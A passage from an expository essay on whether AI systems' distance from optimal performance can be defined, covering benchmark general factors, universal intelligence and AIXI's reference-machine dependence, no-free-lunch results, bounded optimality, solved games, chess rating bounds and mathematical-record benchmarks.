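Even if the general factor is as strong as these studies suggest, it does not follow that AI models have one underlying ability that determines how well they do at everything. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 why this kind of inference fails.

Thomson's idea was that each test draws on many small, independent skills and that different tests share some of them. If there are 100 such skills and each test score is the sum of 80 picked at random, any two tests will share about 64 skills, and their scores will correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8. With twelve such tests, the first component explains about 82% of the variation, which is similar to the results for AI models, even though nothing in the example corresponds to general ability.

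Other mechanisms can have the same effect. For example, separate abilities may strengthen each other as they develop, as when better reading helps someone learn mathematics. Krakauer therefore distinguishes between the general factor as a statistical summary, which nearly everyone accepts, and as a cause, which is still disputed even for humans.

AI models' scores on different benchmarks may also be correlated because developers train the models on much the same internet text and work on many abilities at once. Epoch AI describes two extremes. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on all tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so companies pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

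The difference matters for forecasts. In the deep world, improving a model's coding also brings the model closer to optimal at chemistry. In the contingent world, progress in chemistry stops when companies stop paying for it.

Epoch AI considers the heavy spending on training data for particular industries to be some evidence for the contingent world, but inconclusive. A better test would be a benchmark of an unusual task that no model had trained on. Scores that still followed the general factor would favour the deep world. Such a benchmark is hard to design because companies rarely disclose what their models have trained on.

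### What one factor leaves out

After removing the general factor from its data, Epoch AI found a second, much weaker component. Models high on this component did well at using computers and carrying out office tasks, but badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The component was barely larger than one from random data would be, but Epoch AI takes it seriously because it fits Anthropic's known priorities.

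How many factors researchers find depends partly on their method. A common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it is larger than 95% of those from random data of the same size. Zhu kept one factor under this rule, while *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) could keep up to three in a different dataset. Zhu notes that another team found eight factors in 60 models with looser rules. An earlier study of 29 models found three factors, for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the three-factor model's fit fell short of the usual standard in social science.

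In a more practical test, Zhu checked whether extra factors help to predict scores on four benchmarks of paid professional work and multi-step computer tasks. Zhu held back each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the held-back scores, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors had no advantage with prediction methods based on decision trees, though these methods were less accurate overall. One number therefore accounted for most of the predictable variation, and the extra factors probably added a little.

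Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, had richer data, with more than 4,000 open models' answers to individual questions in six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures. Neither a single factor nor six unrelated abilities could account for the pattern of answers. They preferred a structure with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Larger models scored reliably higher on the general factor, but size had little effect on most of the benchmark factors.

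Hardy and colleagues' data provide weak evidence of the kind of trade-off Gopnik describes. Models trained to follow instructions did better on the factor specific to an instruction-following test and worse on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The evidence is weak because the loss on the MuSR factor varied a good deal between analyses.

Krakauer reports a more general trade-off, in which models gain on some abilities at the expense of others. With the first component removed, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks became negative, and the average was −0.24. Most of this effect is a by-product of the calculation. The first component gave the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero. Positive remainders must then be offset by negative ones, which makes the average correlation about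 −1/4 whatever the models are like. The correlations between particular benchmarks may still be meaningful. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and coding.

### Models with several abilities

Item response theory can include several abilities instead of one. Multidimensional item response theory gives each test-taker an ability θ₁ on one dimension, θ₂ on another, and so on. With two abilities, the most common version is

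P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

where P, σ and d mean the same as in the Rasch model, and a₁ and a₂ are how much each ability matters for that question. Statisticians call this model compensatory, because a surplus of one ability makes up for a shortage of the other. The alternative is a noncompensatory model, in which the test-taker has to succeed on both counts:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the difficulties of the question's two parts.

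Suppose that a question requires an AI system to read a chart and then do arithmetic, and that all the difficulties are 0 and both weights are 1. One system has an ability of 3 in arithmetic and −1 in chart reading. Another has an ability of 1 in both.

| | Compensatory | Noncompensatory |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic 3, chart reading −1 | 88% | 26% |
| Arithmetic 1, chart reading 1 | 88% | 53% |

In the noncompensatory model, even perfect arithmetic would raise the uneven system only to 27%. Nearly all of its distance from full marks comes from chart reading, which a single ability score would not show. The total in *A Definition of AGI* is compensatory, so ten points for knowledge make up for zero for memory, even though a system with those scores would do poorly at a job that needs both.

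Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, fitted models of both kinds to results on 1,040 planning problems. They tested small and medium-sized open LLMs that answered directly, reasoned step by step, or kept notes in files. A model with two noncompensatory abilities best balanced accuracy and simplicity. The first ability is working out which actions are possible and what each would change. The second is recognizing which situations are reachable and which steps every successful plan must include. Larger LLMs and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely affected the second.

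This is fairly good evidence that the planning scores reflect more than one ability, since the two-ability model was better at predicting answers that weren't used to fit it. But it isn't good evidence against compensation, because Huang and colleagues' compensatory version gives every ability the same weight on every problem. Only the sum of the abilities then matters, and since that sum is a single number, this version could hardly have beaten a one-ability model. A fair comparison would let the weights differ between problems.

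### Humans and AI systems on one scale

The limits of a single scale are clearest when humans and AI models take the same tests. Most people get nearly everything right on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many AI models do the opposite. In the ECI, a test-taker with higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark, so no pair of capability scores can account for both results.

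A general factor among AI models does not rule out this kind of reversal, because the factor describes only how the models differ from one another. Suppose three models and a person take two tests.

| | Science test | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 10 |
| Model B | 60 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 30 |
| Person | 30 | 95 |

Among the three models, the tests correlate perfectly and one factor explains all the variation in their scores. Including the person changes the correlation to −0.33. The person beats Model C by 62.5 to 60 on a plain average, but Model C leads by 75 to 46 if science counts three times as much as puzzles. We can't tell from the models' scores which weights are right, because A, B and C finish in the same order with any weights.

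In September 2026, researchers published a version of the ECI with four abilities instead of one. Their test-takers included nine groups of humans, ranging from average people to committees of experts. They named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agentic work (long tasks that a system does by itself), and older question-answering tests. The model is compensatory, meaning that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. It predicted scores that were not used to fit it much better than a one-ability model did, gaining about 1,000 on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, with a margin of error of about 33. Zhu's extra factors improved predictions only slightly, but Zhu's data contained no humans.

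The best AI models probably outperformed every human group on scientific knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, experts scored 81% and the best model scored 95%. On abstract reasoning, the models performed about as well as average or somewhat above-average people and worse than experts. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the experts' lead may already be smaller or gone. Humans also led on the older question-answering tests, but that comparison means little because nobody had run those tests on the newest models.

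Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark in this index had a score, or about six scores per test-taker. Many different sets of abilities and weights fit so few scores equally well, and at first the runs split between two different sets of abilities. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that new models in a family tend to improve on older ones. Both assumptions are plausible, but the four abilities depend on them as well as on the scores.

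Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. In the six, AI models were on course to overtake committees of experts at agentic work by mid-2027, and the best models were above average people on abstract reasoning. In the four, the models were about to pass every human group at agentic work, but the best were below average people on abstract reasoning. Both solutions fit the existing scores equally well. More human results would help most in choosing between them, especially for agentic work, where the human levels depend on a handful of measurements.

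### What a strong factor justifies

A strong general factor justifies using one score to roughly predict how similar systems will do on similar tasks. If a new AI model does well on eleven benchmarks, it will probably do well on a twelfth of the same kind. A company choosing between a model from 2023 and one from 2026 needs little more than a rough prediction of this sort.

The average score is much less reliable for choosing between the best models. When Hardy and colleagues ranked their models by the general factor instead, the two rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. Of the models in the top 1%, only one kept its place. The best models differ so little in general ability that tuning for particular benchmarks can decide their order.

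The factor also doesn't measure how far any of the systems are from optimal. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the correlations unchanged. Suppose three systems score 20, 40 and 60 out of 100 on every test, so one factor explains all of the variation. If they scored 10, 20 and 30, one factor would still explain all of it, but the best system would be 70 points short of full marks instead of 40.

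## Optimal performance defined over all possible tasks

Benchmark scores are not enough to identify an optimum, so some theorists define one. They average a system's performance over every task a computer program could specify, giving simple tasks more weight than complex ones, and define the optimum as the highest average any system could achieve. This is roughly the universal intelligence that Hassabis distinguished from general intelligence. If the definition worked, every system would have a single distance from optimal, and nobody would need to choose between benchmarks.

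### A universal measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, a rule that returns an observation and a reward for each action, and π is a policy, a rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, always guessing "one" wins half the time. A better policy also tracks past results, in case the coins are biased. Chess, translation or running a company can all take this form, with suitable actions and rewards.

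V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. Legg and Hutter only allow environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so that no single environment can outweigh the rest.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits can print them. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate.

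The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58 next. On this measure, Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess, which has little weight. A crude program that records which actions have worked best scores higher.

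The policy with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had designed a few years earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in. It starts with the weights in the formula and increases the weight of hypotheses that predict its observations well. At each step it chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all the hypotheses. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose 14 co-authors include Legg and Hutter, still treats AIXI as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence.

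AIXI is optimal only on average, given the weights assigned to environments and given that it starts out not knowing which one it is in, so it does not get the highest reward in every environment. For example, a stranger might lay out twenty $10 notes and ask "Yes or no?" about each in turn. A player who says yes gets the note, except in round 13, when the stranger shoots anyone who says yes. After twelve rounds, an intelligent player will say yes again, while a player who missed the pattern might say no and survive.

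In theory, the measure has everything needed to define a distance from optimal performance. Its tasks are all computable environments, weighted according to their complexity, and performance is measured by expected reward. AIXI's score is the maximum, so the distance for any policy π is Υ(AIXI) − Υ(π).

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general or run AIXI. This is a practical obstacle, but the optimum is still meaningful. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that ordinary programs can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. A program could store AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table, and if k is large enough, later rewards hardly affect the score. Nobody knows how to fill in such a table, but the scale still has an upper end. Choosing how to weight the tasks is a more fundamental problem than computability.

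### How the reference machine changes the answer

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so theorists calculate Kolmogorov complexity relative to a reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the example of a machine that resembles Lisp, a programming language built around lists. Environments involving lists would have short programs on this machine and therefore a lot of weight. A machine like Prolog, a language built around logical rules, would give more weight to environments with a logical structure.

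The choice of universal machine hardly matters for some purposes. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs through an interpreter, so changing machines lengthens a program by at most the length of the interpreter. In sequence prediction, this adds only a fixed number of errors. But the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula are powers of 2, so a 100-bit interpreter can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents could change with the machine, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment, concedes that the theory replaces an arbitrary choice of prior beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine.

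Leike and Hutter show how large the effect can be. In their version of the measure, later rewards count for less and every score lies between 0 and 1. In one of their example environments, taking action A first leads to a reward of 1 forever, and taking action B first leads to a reward of 0 forever. Suppose this environment has a weight of 0.999, and all computable environments share the other 0.001 in the usual proportions. These weights are legitimate because every computable environment still has some weight.

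A skilled agent that scores 0.9 with the usual weights might happen to choose B first, while an unskilled agent that scores 0.1 chooses A.

| | Usual weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled agent, chooses B first | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Unskilled agent, chooses A first | 0.1 | 0.9991 |

With the new weights, the unskilled agent is almost optimal and the skilled one is almost as bad as possible. Every policy with a fixed first action scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001.

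In a common version of the theory, an environment's weight is the chance that a random program produces it. A simple computer can produce almost exactly the weights in the example. It checks the first ten bits of each program. If they are all zeros, which happens about once in 1,024 random programs, it runs the rest of the program normally. Otherwise, it runs the environment with actions A and B. The computer is universal because it can run any normal program once ten zeros are added to the front.

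### The dogmatic prior

In the example, one bad first action ruins an agent. Leike and Hutter's main result is that a bad choice of machine can determine AIXI's behaviour at every step.

A dogmatic prior is built around any computable policy, however foolish, called the dogma. It includes an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the dogma, but gives no reward forever after the agent departs from it. The prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01.

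An agent that follows the dogma sees the same things whether or not the punishment is real, so it never becomes less confident than it was at the start, when it put the probability that the punishment is real at about 99%. Departing from the dogma can earn at most 1, and only in the remaining 1% of cases, so the expected reward for departing is less than 0.01. AIXI will therefore follow the dogma as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so, even if, without the punishment, it could earn 0.9 by acting differently. For example, suppose AIXI earns a point for each digit it predicts correctly in a string of 0s and 1s. If following the dogma means predicting only every third digit correctly, AIXI will earn a third of the possible points, while guessing at random would earn half on average.

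This result implies that AIXI can score close to the minimum. The lowest-scoring policy avoids reward as skilfully as AIXI seeks it, and a computable policy can imitate it for as many steps as significantly affect the score. If this computable policy is the dogma and ε is small enough, an AIXI with the dogmatic prior will follow it and score almost as badly on the original measure, even though this AIXI is still optimal under the weights of its own reference machine.

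The same method can put almost any agent near the top. If the dogma is "do nothing", AIXI does nothing for as long as rewards matter, and by definition it has the highest possible score with the new weights. An agent that always does nothing must therefore score almost the same. For any gap, however small, some reference machine puts the idle agent within that gap of the optimum.

A statement that an AI system scores 0.2 less than AIXI is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reference machine. On another machine, the same system could be almost optimal or almost as far from optimal as possible.

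### Equal weights and the no-free-lunch theorem

Weighting all possible tasks equally avoids favouring any kind of task, but under the no-free-lunch theorem, every method then does equally well on average.

Suppose there are three boxes, each of which may contain a prize, and a player may open two. If all eight possible arrangements of prizes are equally likely, the player finds at least one prize in six of them, or 75%, whichever two boxes the player opens. Looking into the first box before choosing the second does not help, because its contents give no information about the other two, so every search method scores 75%, even a deliberately bad one.

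A player's distance from optimal in this game depends on whether optimal means finding a prize whenever one exists or doing as well as any method can. At least one prize exists in seven of the eight arrangements, or 87.5%, and every player finds one in 75%, so every player is 12.5 points short of optimal by the first definition. No method can do better than 75%, so every player's distance is zero by the second.

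There is again room for improvement when the tasks are weighted unequally. For example, if the third box always contains a prize, a player who opens it always wins, while one who opens only the first two still wins 75% of the time.

Methods can tie even when some problems are more likely than others. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* shows that methods tie on a finite set of equally likely problems exactly when shuffling any problem's results among its inputs always gives a problem in the set. More generally, *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) explains that for methods to tie, problems with the same results in a different order must be equally likely. In the game, a single prize must be equally likely to be in any of the boxes. For problems with infinitely many possible inputs, whether methods tie depends on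 how mathematicians extend the theorem.

Igel and Toussaint argue that practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. On a map of heights, for example, neighbouring points usually have similar heights, so a hiker looking for a summit does well to walk uphill. Shuffling the heights would produce a map unlike any real landscape.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says the theorems are most useful for showing what people assume when they prefer one method to another. Engineers often choose between learning algorithms by cross-validation, picking the one that does best on data it was not trained on. Picking the worst one would work just as well on average, unless the problems people face are related in some way to the algorithms they are choosing between. Wolpert says nobody has stated this assumption formally.

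Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure because their weights are unequal. This is correct, but it means that the headroom depends entirely on the weights. There is no headroom with equal weights, and with weights based on simplicity, the headroom depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine for which every policy gets the same score. It combines the agent's actions with random bits before passing them to the environment, so nothing the agent does affects its rewards. The construction works only if rewards stop counting after a fixed number of steps, and the machine is unnatural because it has no short programs.

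### The search for natural weights

Supporters of the universal measure can reply that these machines are contrived and that a natural one would give sensible results, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural.

Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to determine which computers are simple without relying on human taste. A universal computer fed random programs will sometimes imitate another computer, which can then imitate a third, and so on. If this random walk settled into spending a stable share of its time at each computer, the shares would show which computers were simple. Contrived computers would presumably get small shares, because others would rarely imitate them by chance. But Müller proved that no such stable shares exist. Restricting the search to a smaller set of computers does not give a unique answer either, because relabelling the outputs of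 every computer in a suitable set produces another set that is just as good.

Another proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using a short interpreter. Someone still has to choose the standard machine, and the test lets some bad machines through. The machine with actions A and B needs only ten extra bits to run normal programs, and a machine with a dogmatic prior needs only seven if ε is 0.01. Leike and Hutter calculate that the standard machine can imitate the dogmatic one using little more than a description of the standard machine, the dogma and ε, which is short if the dogma is "do nothing".

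Legg and Veness built a test with a simple reference machine to see whether its results made sense. They chose BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added a ninth for randomness. Their software generated random BF programs and ran each one as an environment, so shorter programs came up more often and they didn't have to calculate complexity. They tested most agents in 10,000 environments each. Half had reversed rewards, which gave an agent that acted at random an expected score of zero.

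With 100,000 steps per environment, the agents ranked as expected. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, came first, followed by agents that learned which actions gave the most reward, and then the random agent. MC-AIXI learned slowly and did not come first in shorter runs. Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape or the order of its outputs made little difference.

This is some evidence that an ordinary machine need not give absurd rankings, but it is weak, because all the variants were close relatives of BF, and Legg and Veness themselves call the result one data point. The test also doesn't measure distance from optimal, since nobody knows what AIXI would score on it.

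Legg and Veness also reply that AIXI would score well on any machine if it could first train on sample environments from that machine. In the example with actions A and B, training would teach it to choose A. But the agent's score then depends on what it learned in advance, so the definition has to specify the training too. Even with training allowed, the idle agent can still be almost optimal on a suitable machine.

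In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) uses language models as reference machines. The test asks an AI system to continue sequences such as H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, which are the first letters of the chemical elements in order. A question's difficulty is the number of bits needed, given the sequence so far, to specify the best hint that leads the reference model to the answer, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model processes on the way. Hints that the reference model considers likely need fewer bits, so ideas that are common in human writing count as simple.

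Hernández-Orallo tested twelve AI systems with three small reference models. For three of the systems, the table gives the difficulty, in bits, at which the fitted success rate fell to two thirds.

| AI system | Qwen3-8B as reference | Qwen3-14B as reference | Phi-4 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 194 | 129 | 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 167 | 116 | 130 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88 | 69 | 59 |

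The ranking is fairly stable across reference models, although GPT-5.6 Sol leads with two of them and Claude Fable 5.1 with the third. The thresholds vary more, and GPT-5.6 Sol's is 50% higher with Qwen3-8B than with Qwen3-14B. Part of that difference arises because the reference models approved different sets of questions, which is also an effect of the choice of reference machine. With Qwen3-14B, difficulty predicted the systems' results well (correlation −0.79). The test can therefore rank systems and set questions that no current system can answer, but it cannot measure distance from optimal because its scale, like that of the Epoch Capabilities Index, has no upper limit.

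Hernández-Orallo considers it an advantage that language models bring human culture into the measure, but acknowledges a bias towards English and Western culture. It may be sensible to give up on weights that are independent of human interests, as he does. Genewein and colleagues note that people who want AI to be useful in this world may not care about its average performance over all computable worlds. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them.

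### Optimality without weights

If no weights are natural, a definition of optimality that doesn't use any might be better. The best-known candidate is Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal for any choice of reference machine.

Every policy is Pareto optimal when the tasks include all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove this by supposing that a rival does better than a given policy in some environment. The two must then choose different actions at some point after the same history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent chooses as the given policy does and 0 forever if it chooses anything else. The rival does worse there, so it does not match or beat the given policy in every environment. By this argument,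 even an agent that always does nothing is Pareto optimal. Pareto comparisons are more useful on a fixed set of benchmarks, where one AI system can beat another on all of them.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) treats the comparison of two agents as an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. With infinitely many environments, the votes can decide every comparison without any single environment determining the result. This requires a rule for which groups of environments count as a majority, and mathematicians can prove that suitable rules exist but cannot write one down. The result then depends on the choice of rule instead of a choice of weights. Such elections also show only which agent is better, not by how much.

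A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall, averaged over time, shrinks to zero in every computable environment. The shortfall at each step is the difference between the policy's expected future reward and the highest expected future reward that any policy could achieve from the same position. This definition does not depend on the reference machine. AIXI fails to meet it because it stops exploring too soon, but BayesExp, a policy that the computer scientist Tor Lattimore designed to explore more, does meet it.

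Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good definition. BayesExp has to explore even when it expects disastrous results. An agent can also meet the definition by falling into a trap, because the definition compares its policy only with what is still possible. A robot that drives off a cliff on its first day behaves optimally from then on, since nothing it could do at the bottom would earn more reward. The definition also has no time limit. Two policies can both meet it even if one takes an hour to become competent and the other takes a billion years, so it doesn't measure how far either is from optimal today.

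### The best program for a given computer

AIXI has unlimited computing power, which no real system has. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose comparing a program with the best program that could run on the same computer. A program is bounded optimal if no other program for that computer would do better on average in a given set of environments. The time a program spends computing counts against it, because the environment keeps changing while it computes. A computer with limited memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must be bounded optimal.

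Suppose a computer can run only three programs, and each faces two tasks. A faster computer can also run a fourth program, D.

| Program | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Average with equal weights | Average if task 1 counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.725 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.425 |
| D (faster computer only) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.875 |

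With equal weights, program A is 0.05 below the best program that the slower computer can run. If task 1 counts three times as much, A is the best program and its distance from optimal is zero. On the faster computer, A's distance with equal weights rises to 0.30, even if A gains nothing from the extra speed. A's distance from optimal is therefore well defined only after someone chooses the weights and the computer.

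Legg and Hutter object to including resource limits in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. They have a point about the word "intelligence", but someone who asks how much better an AI system could be usually means better on hardware that could exist, which makes resource limits part of the question.

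The optimum also depends on what a system knows at the start. Suppose each coin in the two-coin game lands heads 90% of the time. A player who knows this will always guess "two" and win 81% of the rounds. A player who doesn't know it has to learn it, and will win fewer rounds at first. The best average result an uninformed player could achieve depends on how likely each bias is, so calculating it requires weights over the possible coins. An uninformed player is further from optimal if the optimum is defined by a player who knows the coins than if it is defined by the best player who doesn't.

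An AI system's distance from optimal is defined once the tasks and their weights, the scoring rule, the starting knowledge and the computing limits are fixed. The idea of a universal optimum that needs no such choices is no longer tenable after Leike and Hutter's results. Even when the distance is defined, people cannot calculate it for most programs and tasks. A one-kilobyte program can take about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different forms, so nobody can find the best one by trying them all. For some restricted designs, however, Russell and Subramanian show that it is possible to construct a program and prove that it is the best.

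## Tasks where the best possible performance is known or bounded

Weights are unnecessary when there is only one task. Once someone fixes the task's scoring rule and resource limits, there is a limit to how well any system could do. Mathematicians or programmers have proved exactly what that limit is for some tasks, and that it lies within a certain range for many more.

### Solved games

Every position in a game like chess or noughts and crosses has a minimax value, which is the result if neither player makes a mistake from then on. The value of the empty board in noughts and crosses is a draw.

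In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) proved that Othello is also a draw. The game has roughly 10²⁸ possible positions, too many to check one by one, but a proof that a player can avoid losing needs only one adequate reply to each of the opponent's moves. Takizawa applied this principle to choose a set of positions with 36 empty squares, then used a modified version of Edax, a strong Othello program, to work out the result of each on a computer cluster. Takizawa also wrote a program that never loses, which looks up the early part of the game in a table of results and uses Edax for the rest.

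Game theorists call Othello weakly solved because they know the value of the starting position, a draw, and a strategy that achieves it. A strong solution would give the value of every position. The weak solution is enough to confirm that a program that never loses from the starting position achieves the best result it can guarantee. But counting a program's mistakes in games where both sides play badly may require the values of early positions that the proof skipped.

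Programmers have strongly solved chess for positions with only a few pieces. They started from checkmates and worked backwards, recording in a table whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses the tables for up to six pieces to find mistakes in real games. It defines a blunder as a move that worsens the minimax value, for example by turning a win into a draw. The data contain 24.6 million positions from amateur games and 880,000 from top tournaments, leaving out lost positions, where no move can be a blunder.

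In solved chess endgames, an optimal player has a blunder rate of zero, so the upper end of the scale is known. How far a player falls short of it still depends on the positions. Anderson and colleagues found that the difficulty of a position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock. A strong player who faces hard endgames can therefore have a higher blunder rate than a weaker player who faces easy ones.

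### How far chess programs are from perfect play

Nobody has solved chess from the starting position, but the computer scientist Kenneth Regan found a way to put an upper limit on how far the best programs can be from perfect play, in seminar notes from the University at Buffalo, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). Regan calls a program "top-class" if its expected score is at least 25% against every possible opponent, with a draw counting as half a point. A program that draws half its games and loses the rest just meets this standard.

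The bound follows from the Elo formula, which gives a program an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) against an opponent rated D points higher. If this score is at least 0.25, then 10^(D/400) is at most 3, and D is at most 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191. No player, even a perfect one, can then be rated more than 191 points above a top-class program. Regan rounds this to 200 and concludes that if Stockfish 17, a leading program, is top-class, no rating can be higher than the 3800s.

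The same calculation works for other guarantees:

| Program's guaranteed score against any opponent | Most rating points that any player can be ahead |
|---|---|
| 10% | 382 |
| 25% | 191 |
| 40% | 70 |
| 50% | 0 |

The arithmetic is certain, but the 25% guarantee is a conjecture. Regan thinks it plausible for the best programs on ordinary hardware, with two hours per game plus 30 seconds per move, provided they vary their moves a little at random. Otherwise, an opponent who knew the program could steer towards positions that it plays badly. There is no perfect opponent to test the conjecture against. If the true guarantee is only 10%, the gap could be twice as large.

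Regan also tried to estimate the rating of perfect play by extrapolation. Higher-rated players choose a chess program's preferred move more often and make smaller errors, as measured by the program, so Regan extended these trends to perfect agreement and zero error. Perfect agreement corresponded to a rating above 5000, while zero error corresponded to about 3190 in data from late 2024, several hundred points below the ratings of existing programs. Regan explains that the program used to evaluate the moves had a strength of only about 3100 to 3200, and that even leading programs agree on the best move only about 75% of the time. Evaluators in other fields who use an imperfect judge face the same problem, because a system that disagrees with the judge may be either wrong or better than the judge.

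### Perfect play and winning play

A player who never makes a minimax mistake does not necessarily win the most games. Anderson and colleagues point out that two moves may both draw with best play, although one gives the opponent much harder problems. Choosing that move is called speculative play.

Suppose a player in a drawn position has three possible moves, and the opponent loses after any mistake.

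| Move | Result with best play | Chance that the opponent makes a mistake | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Draw | 5% | 0.525 |
| Tricky | Draw | 30% | 0.65 |
| Bluff | Loss | 90% | 0.90 |

The bluff scores best against this opponent, but it is a blunder by the minimax definition because it scores 0 against a perfect opponent, while the other two moves score 0.5. "Optimal" can therefore mean the best result a player can guarantee or the best average result against a stated group of opponents.

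Elo ratings reflect results against actual opponents. A program that always chose the quiet draw could be rated lower than one that made occasional mistakes but set good traps, so perfect play in the minimax sense doesn't have a single rating. Regan's bound avoids this problem because it covers every possible opponent, including one that knows exactly how to exploit the program.

### Mathematical records and proven bounds

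In many mathematical problems, the goal is to find the largest or smallest object with a certain property. There is often a record, the best object anyone has found, and a proven bound that no object can beat. The optimum lies somewhere between the two.

Zhang (2026), in *The Endless Exam*, turned 69 such problems into a benchmark. As far as Zhang knows, nobody has found the optimum for any of them. One problem uses a six-dimensional grid in which each coordinate runs from 0 to 4 and wraps around, so that 0 follows 4. The task is to choose as many of its 15,625 points as possible without including three that are evenly spaced along a line. The record is 649 points, and the upper bound is 7,497. A system that matches the record has reached 8.7% of the bound. Its solution might be optimal, or one ten times as large might exist.

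The table also includes some other problems from Zhang's experiments. A cap set is a set of points with no three in a line, on a grid with three values per coordinate.

| Problem | Record | Proven bound | Record compared with bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cap set in 6 dimensions | 112 | 112 | 100% |
| Largest network with at most 4 links per node and 5 steps between any two nodes | 364 | 485 | 75% |
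| Fewest multiplications needed to multiply a 4×4 matrix by a 4×5 matrix | 61 | 20 | 33% |
| Largest cap set in 12 dimensions | 12,928 | 50,571 | 26% |
| Largest set without evenly spaced points, as above | 649 | 7,497 | 8.7% |

On the two cap-set problems, the same method gave a provably optimal result in one case and a result an unknown distance from optimal in the other. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 112 points in six dimensions, which is the maximum. In twelve dimensions it combined two such sets to get 112², or 12,544 points. This is 97% of the record but 25% of the upper bound, and nobody knows how much of the remaining 75% is achievable.

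Zhang scores results in two ways. Relative quality compares a result with a reference, so a system that finds 325 points when the reference is 649 scores about 0.5. Gap closed measures progress from the reference h to the bound b on a logarithmic scale. When larger is better, a result a that beats the reference scores

ln(a/h) / ln(b/h)

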